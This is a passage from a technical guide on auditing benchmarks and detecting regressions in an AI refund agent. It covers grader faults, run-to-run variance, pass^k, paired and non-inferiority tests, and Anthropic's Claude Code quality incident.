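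Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit couldn't detect false passes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports several from an audit of nine public benchmarks that require models to apply written rules. In one office task, the agent has to tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the correct totals but reversed the budget decisions, and the grader gave them full marks. In a scheduling task, the instructions allow at most one hour between requests, but the grader allows 24.

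Grading errors can also cause serious false failures, in which correct answers are marked wrong. The scorer for a set of tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, although the answers hadn't changed. In another tax benchmark, the program that calculated the expected answers didn't replace a negative amount with zero. Fixing that one line changed 27 of the 300 expected answers.

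Xiao and Cai show that a scorer can be faulty even when every label is right. They chose benchmarks and cases where they could trace a fault to its source, so their results don't measure how common such faults are.

### Scores that change for the wrong reason

Faulty grading can make a strong model look weak. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved chance, so nobody could reproduce their exact results. After fixes, and with less restrictive control code, the model scored 95%. Kirgis and colleagues report that strict number matching caused an underestimate of 17%, so most of the 53-point rise must have come from the other fixes and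 the change in control code.

Faults can also inflate a model's score. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* gives an example from Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. In an evaluation of an AI data analyst, a newer model scored nine points higher than its predecessor. Before reporting the gain, Buleandra read the transcripts and noticed that the newer model kept adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns. The clauses happened to avoid a defect in the test software. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

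### An audit procedure

The shop should audit its 200 sampled cases before relying on them. It can start by running each case's reference solution, but this misses any mistake that the solution and the expected answer share. In the tax benchmark with the missing zero, the expected answers came from the faulty program, so running it again would not have revealed any of the 27 mistakes. It therefore helps to have a second person write a solution from the policy alone, at least for the critical cases.

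Next, the shop runs a do-nothing agent, which greets the customer and never calls a tool. Three of the airline answers that Cuadron and colleagues corrected had required no action, when the agent should have cancelled, changed or booked a flight. A do-nothing agent would have left the database exactly as those answers required. If the shop's do-nothing agent passes 25 cases, some may be order queries that correctly leave the database unchanged. Those cases need a grader that also checks the reply.

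The third check is to look at pass rates over many trials. Anthropic's guide says that when a frontier model never passes a task, the usual cause is a broken task. Five failed trials aren't enough to show this, because an agent with a 30% chance of passing a hard but fair case will fail all five about 17% of the time (0.7^5). The chance that it fails 20 out of 20 is below 0.1%. Kirgis and colleagues also looked for tasks that more capable models failed more often than less capable ones.

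A case that always passes may be easy, but if a deliberately wrong solution also passes, the grader is broken. The team should also look at cases whose results vary between trials, because an ambiguous instruction or a policy loophole may be the cause.

Then people read transcripts, and they need to read passes as well as failures, because an audit of failures alone can only raise the score. Suppose the agent passes 170 of the 200 cases. The team reads all 30 failures and finds that five should have passed. Correcting those raises the pass rate from 85% to 87.5%. The team then reads a random 60 of the passes and finds that three should have failed, which suggests about 8.5 false passes among the 170. With both corrections, the pass rate is (170 + 5 − 8.5) / 200, or about 83%.

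### Using a model to find suspects

Language models can reduce how much reviewers have to read. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment and asks it to find contradictions. They tested it on 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had separately identified 24 issues. For τ-bench airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues gave two models the policy, the expected answer and a failed transcript, and asked them whether the task was at fault.

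| Auditor | Tasks | Known faults it found | Share of flagged tasks that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, best single model | Bioinformatics | 13 of 24 (54%) | Not measured |
| BenchGuard, five models pooled | Bioinformatics | 20 of 24 (83%) | Not measured |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 23 of 25 (92%) | 23 of 35 (66%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 24 of 25 (96%) | 24 of 33 (73%) |

The five BenchGuard models produced 383 reports for less than $15. Many matched nothing on the experts' list, but some of these identified real problems. In one task, all five models noticed something the experts had missed: the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. Tu and colleagues designed BenchGuard for tasks with a definite output and exclude open-ended conversation, so the airline results are a better guide for a refund agent.

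Those results look better than they are, because half of the airline tasks were faulty. An auditor that flagged all 50 would have found every fault and been right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine of the 25 sound tasks, or 36%. If 20 of the shop's 200 cases are faulty and the same rates apply, the model will catch about 19 of them and also flag about 65 sound cases. Fewer than a quarter of its flags will be right, so the team can't let the model rewrite or delete the cases it flags, but the team will have to read only about 84 cases instead of 200.

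Kirgis and colleagues also told the model to stop if the trial had passed, so it can't find false passes under their instructions. To find them, the shop needs to give the model passed transcripts with a separate prompt, asking which rule, if any, the agent broke.

A person then decides what to do about each suspect case. An engineer can repair a grader that misreads a number, but the head of customer service decides any change to what the agent should have done. If the repair affects only the grader or the expected answer, the team can regrade the transcripts it already has, as Xiao and Cai did with their tax answers. If the repair changes the policy, the database or the simulated customer's instructions, the old transcripts no longer apply and the team has to run new trials.

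## Recording how the current agent behaves

Once the shop has repaired its cases, it can run them on the agent that serves customers today and save the results as a baseline. To use the baseline later, it needs to know exactly what it ran and how much the results vary between identical runs.

### The configuration record

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A new line in the prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Companies that called the same models directly through the API saw no change.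 A record containing only the model's name would not have shown any of the three changes.

Control code can make an even bigger difference. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Devstral-2 with two sets of control code. It solved 63.5% of the software tasks with one and 34.9% of the same tasks with the other.

The shop therefore records everything that could affect a result.

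| Item | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, full dated name, and any version code the provider returns |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and length limits, including defaults the shop never chose |
| Prompt | Full text and its hash |
| Tools | Names, descriptions, order and code version |
| Retrieval index | A dated copy of the help pages and policy documents the agent can search |
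| Control code | Code version, including the rules for retries and for trimming long conversations |
| Environment | Software image, starting database, memory limits and timeouts |
| Simulated user | Model, settings and instructions |
| Graders | Code version, judge model and judge prompt |
| Cases | Version of the golden set |
| Date | Start and end time of every run |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and the code changes if anybody alters even one character. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose keeping a record of such hashes in version control and scanning it after every change and on a schedule. They test their wider framework only in simulation, but the scheduled scan is an easy way to catch an edit that somebody made outside the usual process.

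The environment row matters because the resources available to an agent can affect its scores. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran a benchmark of command-line tasks with six allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by six percentage points between the most and least generous allocations. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra mainly prevented spurious crashes. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they had previously failed. A refund agent needs little memory, but a short timeout on the order database could affect its scores in a similar way.

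The shop also saves every trial with its case identifier, run number, outcome and transcript, because it couldn't recover those details from an average.

### What a provider can change

A team that runs an open model on its own machines can keep the model, serving software and hardware unchanged, but a team that rents a model from a provider controls none of these. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a provider can make, including further training, changes to a hidden system prompt, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money.

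The shop should at least use a dated model name rather than a general one that the provider can point at newer versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same general name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A dated model name doesn't guarantee stable behaviour either. Chen and colleagues checked the length of answers from 40 supposedly frozen models in Chatbot Arena and found it stable for only eight. Answers from one dated version of GPT-4 shrank by about 4% a month. Providers may not be responsible for all of the shrinkage, because people's questions changed over the same period and the analysis adjusted only for the opposing model, the length of the question and whether it was in English.

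In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by sending an identical request every time. Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour, for more than four months in all, and asked for one token in reply. They then compared the average log probabilities in each set of 24 replies with those in the next 24. They flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

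Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, which anyone can download. Companies that host open models accounted for about four-fifths of the services in the study, but after adjusting for how long the researchers watched each service, open models still changed roughly four times as often as the others. The researchers found no changes in the 19 OpenAI services. Two providers replied to questions about suspected changes, and both declined to give details.

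Monitoring one model this way costs about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway, returned log probabilities. The method also can't show whether a change has made the service worse for customers. One of the 37 changes, for example, seems to have been a superficial one in how the service converted tokens to text. An alarm is therefore a good reason to run the golden set again.

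Other evidence of silent changes is weaker. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They say this happened without a version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study openly compared two different versions. Chishti and colleagues also saw Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspected a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could easily have been chance.

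### Repeated runs of an unchanged agent

To tell a silent change from random variation, a team needs to know how much an unchanged agent varies. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days. One task was to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. Vasilyev measured ordinary noise by comparing the two runs from each day, which differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per action, depending on the chatbot.

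Three changes stood out against the baseline. When Mistral's chatbot moved to a new system halfway through the month, its comments on the actions became about three times longer and its stated confidence fell by about one point out of five. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments on exactly the six days when it gave a different training cutoff date. Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores on five days in one week, then went back to normal. Users of Opus 5 could detect this change only from the scores.

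Vasilyev used consumer chat websites, where providers probably change more than they do in an API, so the shop shouldn't expect three changes a month. The study is also flawed because the order of the listed actions changed from day to day but not between runs on the same day. This probably explains why runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than runs on the same day. Anyone who overlooked the order would have mistaken this difference for drift.

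The shop could run the same 40 cases every night, three times each, while keeping its own prompt, tools and control code unchanged. Because the cases are fixed, changes in what customers ask for can't affect the result. Suppose the nightly pass rate averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. One night at 88% would be within normal variation, but three nights in a row at 83% would justify a closer look. Measures such as reply length can reveal a change before the pass rate does.

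A new failure can be due to chance rather than drift. In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) ran test suites daily on 35 business agents for three weeks. If a test that used to pass failed, their system rewrote the agent's prompt for an operator to review. They report that 99% of daily runs had no failures, so about seven of the 735 runs had at least one. The suites averaged roughly 52 tests, so a chance failure rate of one in 5,000 trials could account for all seven. An operator should repeat a failed case 10 or 20 times before changing anything.

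### What to measure besides the pass rate

A new version of the refund agent can pass REF-014 even if it asks Dana for her postcode twice, so the baseline includes measures that can change while the pass rate stays the same. The shop's figures below are illustrative. The 95th percentile is the value that only 5% of trials exceed.

| Measure | Current agent | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
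| Tool choices | Looks up the order in 97% of refund trials | The agent is guessing order details |
| Refusals | 4% of trials | The agent is turning away eligible customers |
| Handovers to staff | 22% of trials | The support team will have more work |
| Turns | Median 6, 95th percentile 13 | The agent is asking unnecessary questions |
| Tokens | Median 6,000, 95th percentile 21,000 | The agent is reasoning for longer or repeating tool calls |
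| Cost | Median 4 cents, 95th percentile 15 cents | The provider's price or the token count has changed |
| Latency | Median 9 seconds per reply, 95th percentile 31 | The provider's servers are busier, or effort is higher |
| Severity-weighted failures | 0.010 per trial | The agent is breaking more rules, or more serious ones |

Anthropic measures the time to the first token separately from the time to the last. A customer who sees the start of a reply after one second will probably wait for the rest, but one who sees nothing for 20 seconds may leave.

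Rabanser and colleagues weight each trial that breaks a rule by the severity of its worst violation: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Suppose that in 1,000 trials the refund agent's worst violation is low in 24, medium in four and high in two. The weighted total is 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, or 0.010 per trial. A version with high violations in ten trials and no others has the same score. If a high violation means paying an impostor, the second version does that five times as often, so the shop should report the count at each level beside the weighted score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because an average can hide rare disasters. In their tests on τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

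Averages can also hide occasional long delays. If one version of the agent answers every customer in 20 seconds, and another answers 95 out of 100 in 10 seconds but takes three and a half minutes for the other five, both average 20 seconds. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort because its reasoning occasionally took so long that the screen seemed frozen.

The spread of results can also reveal a change that the average alone would understate. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that Grok 4's scores on one prompt about pseudo-science ranged from 10 to 92 on its public website, with a standard deviation of 30.6. Two weeks later, with no announced new version, the average had more than doubled and the scores ranged only from 70 to 75, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The average didn't change through the API, so a team should take its baseline through the same route that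 its customers use.

### How much scores vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of this variation. They tested three models with two sets of control code and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on 500 software tasks, producing 60,000 transcripts. The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so someone who ran it only once could have reported anything from the worst score to the best.

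Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs ranged from about 1.0 to 1.8 points. In one pair of these runs, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens while planning a repair to a web program, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

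Temperature zero can also make the agent worse. With one set of control code, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Its scores varied just as much at zero. The shop should test its agent at the temperature it uses with customers. Some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature.

The agents in this experiment solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks. An agent that passes 90% of its cases can vary less on each one, but a set of 200 cases averages out less of the variation than a set of 500. The shop therefore has to measure how much its own agent's results vary.

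Relying on a single run can mislead, even in a small comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) compares two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, scored from 0 to 1. After one run of each, one configuration led by 0.054, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. After three runs of each, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task had disappeared.

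### pass^k and pass@k

The pass rate describes a single attempt. For *k* attempts at the same case, pass^k is the probability that all of them succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If the refund agent passes a case 75% of the time, pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%, and pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose customers expect them to work every time. A programmer can choose the best of five suggested fixes, but a customer wants the right refund on the first attempt. For the shop, pass^3 is the chance that three customers in a row with the same request all get the right result.

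Somebody trying to cheat the shop needs the agent to fail only once. If the agent gives an impostor a refund in 2% of attempts, a person who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one refund (1 − 0.98^50).

To estimate both measures, the shop runs each case *m* times and counts the passes, *c*. Then

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*) and pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

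where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If eight trials out of ten pass, pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. The shop repeats this for every case and averages the results.

Raising the overall pass rate to the power *k* gives the correct pass^*k* only if every task is equally hard. With its better control code, Devstral-2 passed 63.5% of trials, and 0.635^5 is about 10%. Its measured pass^5 was 49.1%, because the agent passed many tasks nearly every time and failed many others nearly every time.

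Rabanser and colleagues measure the same thing with a score they call outcome consistency. For a case with pass rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)². It is 1 if all five trials agree, 0.36 if four pass and one fails, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside the pass rate. Five trials are too few for a precise score, since an agent that passes at random half the time would average 0.2 when its true score is 0.

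Even the newest models had low scores. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Faulty cases don't seem to explain the low scores, because removing the 24 flawed airline tasks from τ-bench did not reliably improve them. Token use also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks. This variation makes an agent's costs harder to predict.

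### Variation between cases and between trials

The choice between running more cases and more trials depends on whether the shop wants to know how well the agent does on these 200 cases or on all the requests they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

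Suppose the shop draws 200 cases at random from its traffic and the agent's mean pass rate is 0.90. Pass rates vary between cases because some are harder than others, and this variance is 0.0625. The agent also passes some cases only some of the time, which adds an average within-case variance of 0.0275. These illustrative figures would arise if the agent always passed about 172 of the cases and passed each of the other 28 a little over a quarter of the time.

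With *n* cases, *m* trials of each, a between-case variance *b* and a within-case variance *w*, the standard errors are

√(*w* / *nm*) for these fixed cases, and

√(*b* / *n* + *w* / *nm*) for the wider population of requests.

| Standard error of the pass rate | One trial per case | Five trials per case |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 cases | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| The wider population of requests | 0.021 | 0.018 |

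Running every case five times cuts the uncertainty about these 200 cases by more than half, but barely improves the estimate for customers in general. Even with unlimited trials per case, the standard error of the general estimate would fall only to 0.0177. Running about 265 different cases once each would give the same standard error of 0.018 as running these 200 five times, with 265 trials instead of 1,000.

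Extra trials are still worthwhile if the shop plans to run the same 200 cases on a later version, because case difficulty is then largely the same for both versions. They are also the only way to calculate pass^k or find the 28 unreliable cases.

The shop needs at least two trials per case to separate the two variances. For each case, it calculates *p*(1 − *p*) × *m*/(*m* − 1) from the observed pass rate, then averages the results over all cases to get *w*. To get *b*, it takes the variance of the observed pass rates across cases and subtracts *w*/*m*. Without that subtraction, *b* would include some of the agent's inconsistency between trials of the same case.

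### Noise from shared infrastructure

These formulas assume that trials are independent, which is not quite true on shared servers. Small rounding differences from other customers' requests and different hardware mostly average out over many trials, but a fault that lasts an hour can affect every trial in that hour. Chishti and colleagues cite an August 2025 incident in which Anthropic's routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

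Conditions on the provider's servers may shift the shop's whole pass rate from evening to evening. If that shift has a standard deviation of one percentage point, running all 1,000 trials in one evening gives a standard error for the fixed cases of √(0.005² + 0.01²), or about 0.011, not 0.005. Running each case once on each of five evenings reduces that to about 0.007 at no extra cost, because the good and bad evenings partly cancel out.

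The shop should count timeouts and server errors separately, so that it doesn't blame the prompt for a slow database. It shouldn't delete those trials, though. If the order database also times out for real customers, they don't get their refunds either, and the baseline should include how often that happens.

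## Deciding whether a changed agent has got worse

The shop could save 2 cents a conversation by moving the refund agent to a cheaper model. The current version passes 180 of the 200 sampled cases, and the cheaper version passes 171. (These figures are illustrative.) The drop might be due to chance, and even a real drop might be worth the saving. The shop should decide how large a drop it would accept before it sees the results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a limit that the new version meets.

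### Setting the limit

Statisticians call the largest acceptable loss the margin. Jarmak recommends basing it on the smallest change that would alter the decision, and writing it down before the run.

The cost of each kind of failure is a good starting point. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by its cost and subtracts the total from the value a system delivers. A mishandled complaint costs the shop $40, and complaints are 5% of its traffic, so a one-point drop in the success rate on complaints would cost 2 cents per conversation (0.05 × 0.01 × $40) and wipe out the saving from the cheaper model. A failed order query costs only $1, so it would take a four-point drop on order queries to lose the same amount.

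For severe harms, Abbas and colleagues cap the probability of each one, so that a better average can't compensate for it. The shop might cap the share of impostors it pays at 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the agent stays under that cap, the shop would need 299 different impostor attempts without a single payment.

The shop also has to set two error risks. Here it accepts a 5% risk of releasing a version that is worse than the margin allows, and a 10% risk of blocking a version that is as good as the old one.

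### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If a team releases every new version unless a test shows that it is significantly worse, a worse version is more likely to get through when the test is small. Suppose the shop had run 50 cases and the number of passes fell from 45 to 42, with five cases going from pass to fail and two going the other way. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this bad would happen about 23% of the time, so the fall is not significant. But the true loss could easily be as large as 14 percentage points. As Jarmak puts it, insufficient resolution is not evidence that two systems are equal.

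A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. Medical researchers use it when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the standard one and they need to know that it isn't much less effective. The test assumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the data have to rule that out. In practice, the shop calculates

upper bound on the loss = observed loss + 1.645 × standard error

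and releases the new version only if the bound is below the margin. The 1.645 limits the risk of a bad release to 5%. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level limits false alarms instead, and its risk of a bad release depends on how many cases the team ran.

An equivalence test applies the same logic in both directions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used one to check whether five model updates had left a judge model's agreement with human essay scores unchanged. None passed, but failing the test does not by itself show that agreement changed. The data showed a change for four updates and were inconclusive for the fifth, an update of Llama. Agreement rose when Claude Sonnet moved from version 4 to 4.5 and fell by more when it moved from 4.5 to 4.6.

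### Comparing the same cases

Both versions of the refund agent ran on the same 200 cases, so the shop can compare them case by case.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 166 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 15 |

The versions agree on 181 cases, which can't show which version is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 19. If the versions were equally good, each of those cases would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of 14 or more losses in 19 cases would then be 16,664 / 524,288, or about 0.032.

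If the shop compared 90% with 85.5% as though the results came from separate sets of cases, it would get a probability of about 0.085. With a 5% threshold, this unpaired test would miss the regression that the paired test finds. Some cases are hard for both versions, and pairing removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that across 40 pairs of models, the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many test items as the paired test. For the shop's results, the factor is about 2.3.

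Both probabilities are one-sided because the shop only wants to know whether the agent got worse. The shop has to choose a one-sided test before seeing the results. A two-sided test would give 0.064.

For the non-inferiority test, the observed loss is 4.5 points and the standard error is √(19 − 9²/200) / 200, or 2.2 points. The upper bound on the loss is therefore about 8.0 points. If the shop's margin was three points, the new version fails by about five points.

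An equally good version would probably have failed too, because 200 cases are too few for a three-point margin. When the versions are truly equal, the number of cases needed is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d* / *M*²,

where *M* is the margin, *d* is the share of cases on which the versions disagree, and 1.282 corresponds to the 10% risk of blocking a good version. With *d* at 9.5%, as here, the formula gives these numbers.

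| Margin | Cases needed, one trial each |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,034 |
| 3 points | 904 |
| 5 points | 326 |
| 6.4 points | 200 |

Some of the 14 losses probably happened by chance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong a "negative flip". Given how much the refund agent varies between trials, two runs of the unchanged agent would disagree on about 11 of the 200 cases, and five or six of those would be negative flips. The shop can run the 14 cases ten more times on each version to find out which ones really broke. But it shouldn't put the new results into the comparison unless it also reruns the other cases, because some of the new version's passes were luck too.

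Pairing works only if both versions face the same conditions. Jarmak abandoned one planned comparison because one system received an altered copy of the code while the other worked on the original, even though the task names matched. The graders must be the same too, but even an unchanged judge model may be more lenient with one version than the other. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes a check for this, which tests whether the judge accepts more trials from some agents than from others when the task and reference verdict are the same.

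### Repeated trials and several strata

Running each case five times gives the shop 1,000 results per version but still only 200 situations. Suppose a new version fails three cases in all five trials, the old version passed them every time, and the results for the other cases are unchanged. The probability of such a result by chance is about 0.00003 if the shop counts 15 independent losses, but 0.125 if it counts three cases. The trials leave little doubt that the agent now fails those three cases, but they are much weaker evidence that it has got worse for customers in general, because another sample of requests might have included three that it now handles better.

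The safest method is to keep all the trials of a case together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this with a bootstrap. For the shop, it draws 200 cases at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and takes every trial of both versions for each case. It then recalculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The upper bound is the value that 95% of the recalculated losses fall below. Treating the trials as independent would make that bound too low. The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of cases. Jarmak cites an experiment in which it gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 5% when it had fewer than ten runs to resample.

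As with the baseline, extra trials help most when the shop is measuring performance on a fixed set of cases. If the cheaper model's effect varies between cases about as much as the 14 losses and five gains suggest, one trial per case supports a margin of 4.9 points for these 200 cases and 6.4 points for traffic in general. Five trials per case reduce those margins to about 2.2 and 4.7 points. For routine changes, the shop can therefore use a tight margin on its fixed set and accept a looser one for its traffic.

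Testing more strata also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the shop tests four strata separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 strata, the chance is about 64%. The Holm correction keeps this chance to at most 5%. The shop sorts its probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% / 4, the next with 5% / 3, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. If the two smallest are 0.010 for refunds and 0.020 for complaints, refunds count as worse because 0.010 is below 0.0125, but complaints don't because 0.020 is above 0.0167.

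Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If a version must pass in every stratum, the risk of releasing one that is unacceptable in some stratum stays at 5% without correction. But a version as good as the old one, with a 90% chance of passing each of four tests, passes all four only about 66% of the time. The shop could require non-inferiority only for refunds and complaints, where mistakes do the most harm, and check the other strata for clear regressions.

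### AgentAssay's three verdicts

*AgentAssay* gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, so that a team with too few trials can say so. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate and compares it with a required rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If the shop required 85%, the old version's 180 passes would give an interval from 85.1% to 93.4%, which is a pass. The new version's 171 passes would give 80.0% to 89.7%, which is inconclusive.

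When comparing two versions, *AgentAssay* reports a fail if the fall is both statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. The second condition stops a very large test from blocking a release over a trivial fall. But if the true fall and the minimum are both ten points, the team will miss the regression about half the time, however many trials it runs, because the observed fall will be smaller than ten. A team that wants to catch ten-point falls reliably should set a lower minimum.

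*AgentAssay* also uses Abraham Wald's sequential test, which checks the evidence after every trial and stops as soon as it is strong enough. To test a pass rate of 90% against 80%, the shop keeps a running score. Each pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, so one failure cancels about six passes. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a missed regression, the agent passes the test if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. The test can therefore end after 20 straight passes or five straight failures.

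Some of the trial counts in *AgentAssay* don't follow from its formulas. The table shows the paper's example of a fall from 90% to 80%, with the same two error risks.

| Test | Printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials, one version against a required rate | 109 | 190 |
| Fixed number of trials, two versions compared | No figure | 215 per version |
| Sequential test, true pass rate 90% | 52 on average | 54 on average |
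| Sequential test, true pass rate 80% | 34 on average | 54 on average |

Even the recalculated 190 is too high for testing a single version, because the formula includes a factor of two that applies only when comparing two versions. A standard calculation gives 102. The sequential test, at 54, therefore saves about half of the trials. Comparing 54 with 215 would overstate the saving as three-quarters. The sequential test needs fewer trials than a comparison of two versions mainly because it takes the old version's 90% as known instead of measuring it.

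*AgentAssay* recommends running at most 30 trials per scenario in automated pipelines and describes that as adequate for detecting falls of 15 points or more. But by its own formula for comparing two versions, detecting a fall from 90% to 75% takes 106 trials per version.

If a team runs an ordinary test and checks it every evening, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the team can't get the same saving that way. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values, which stay valid whenever the team stops. A simple version starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.4 for every case that goes from pass to fail and by 0.6 for every case that goes from fail to pass. If the versions are equally good, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Being able to stop at any time requires extra trials. The shop's 14 losses and five gains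 give a score of only 8.6, so it would have to keep testing, although McNemar's test on the same results was significant.

### Behavioural fingerprints

A pass-or-fail result discards most of what a transcript contains. *AgentAssay* summarises each transcript as a list of 14 numbers, called a behavioural fingerprint. They include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and how much the trial cost. Hotelling's T² test compares the average fingerprints of two versions. It measures the difference relative to the usual variation between trials, so an extra 50 tokens count for more if the agent's replies are usually about the same length.

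The *AgentAssay* experiment ran 7,605 trials across five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), at a total cost of $227. The paper reports that fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time and pass-or-fail tests never did. However, every agent passed every trial in that comparison, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect. Nobody had deliberately made an agent worse either, so there is no way to tell how many of the fingerprint alarms were correct. The paper also gives the detection rate as 79% elsewhere.

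The reported savings have similar limits. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials every time, 78% fewer than a fixed test of 100, because an agent that never fails always reaches the pass boundary at the same point. An agent with a pass rate near 85% would need many more trials. *AgentAssay* also reports that its "full system" saves 100% by analysing stored transcripts, but a new version has no transcripts until it runs, and the paper acknowledges elsewhere that testing one for regressions requires new trials.

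An agent's fingerprint can change whether the agent gets better or worse. If the cheaper model finds an order with one search instead of two, its fingerprint changes and customers wait less. A version that skips the identity check would also make fewer tool calls, but it would be less secure. When a fingerprint changes, the shop should read transcripts and run more trials on the affected cases, and use the golden set to judge whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

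### The Claude Code incident

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026 got past Anthropic's tests in different ways.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium. In its evaluations, medium effort had scored slightly lower on most tasks but responded much faster, which Anthropic considered a good trade. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change. More trials would not have prevented this mistake, because Anthropic already knew about the lower scores and misjudged how much users would mind.

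On 26 March, a change meant to make idle sessions faster and cheaper to resume introduced a bug in Claude Code. Claude Code should have deleted the model's earlier reasoning only once, but it kept deleting it. The model continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, and began to repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the system could no longer reuse text it had already processed.

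The bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

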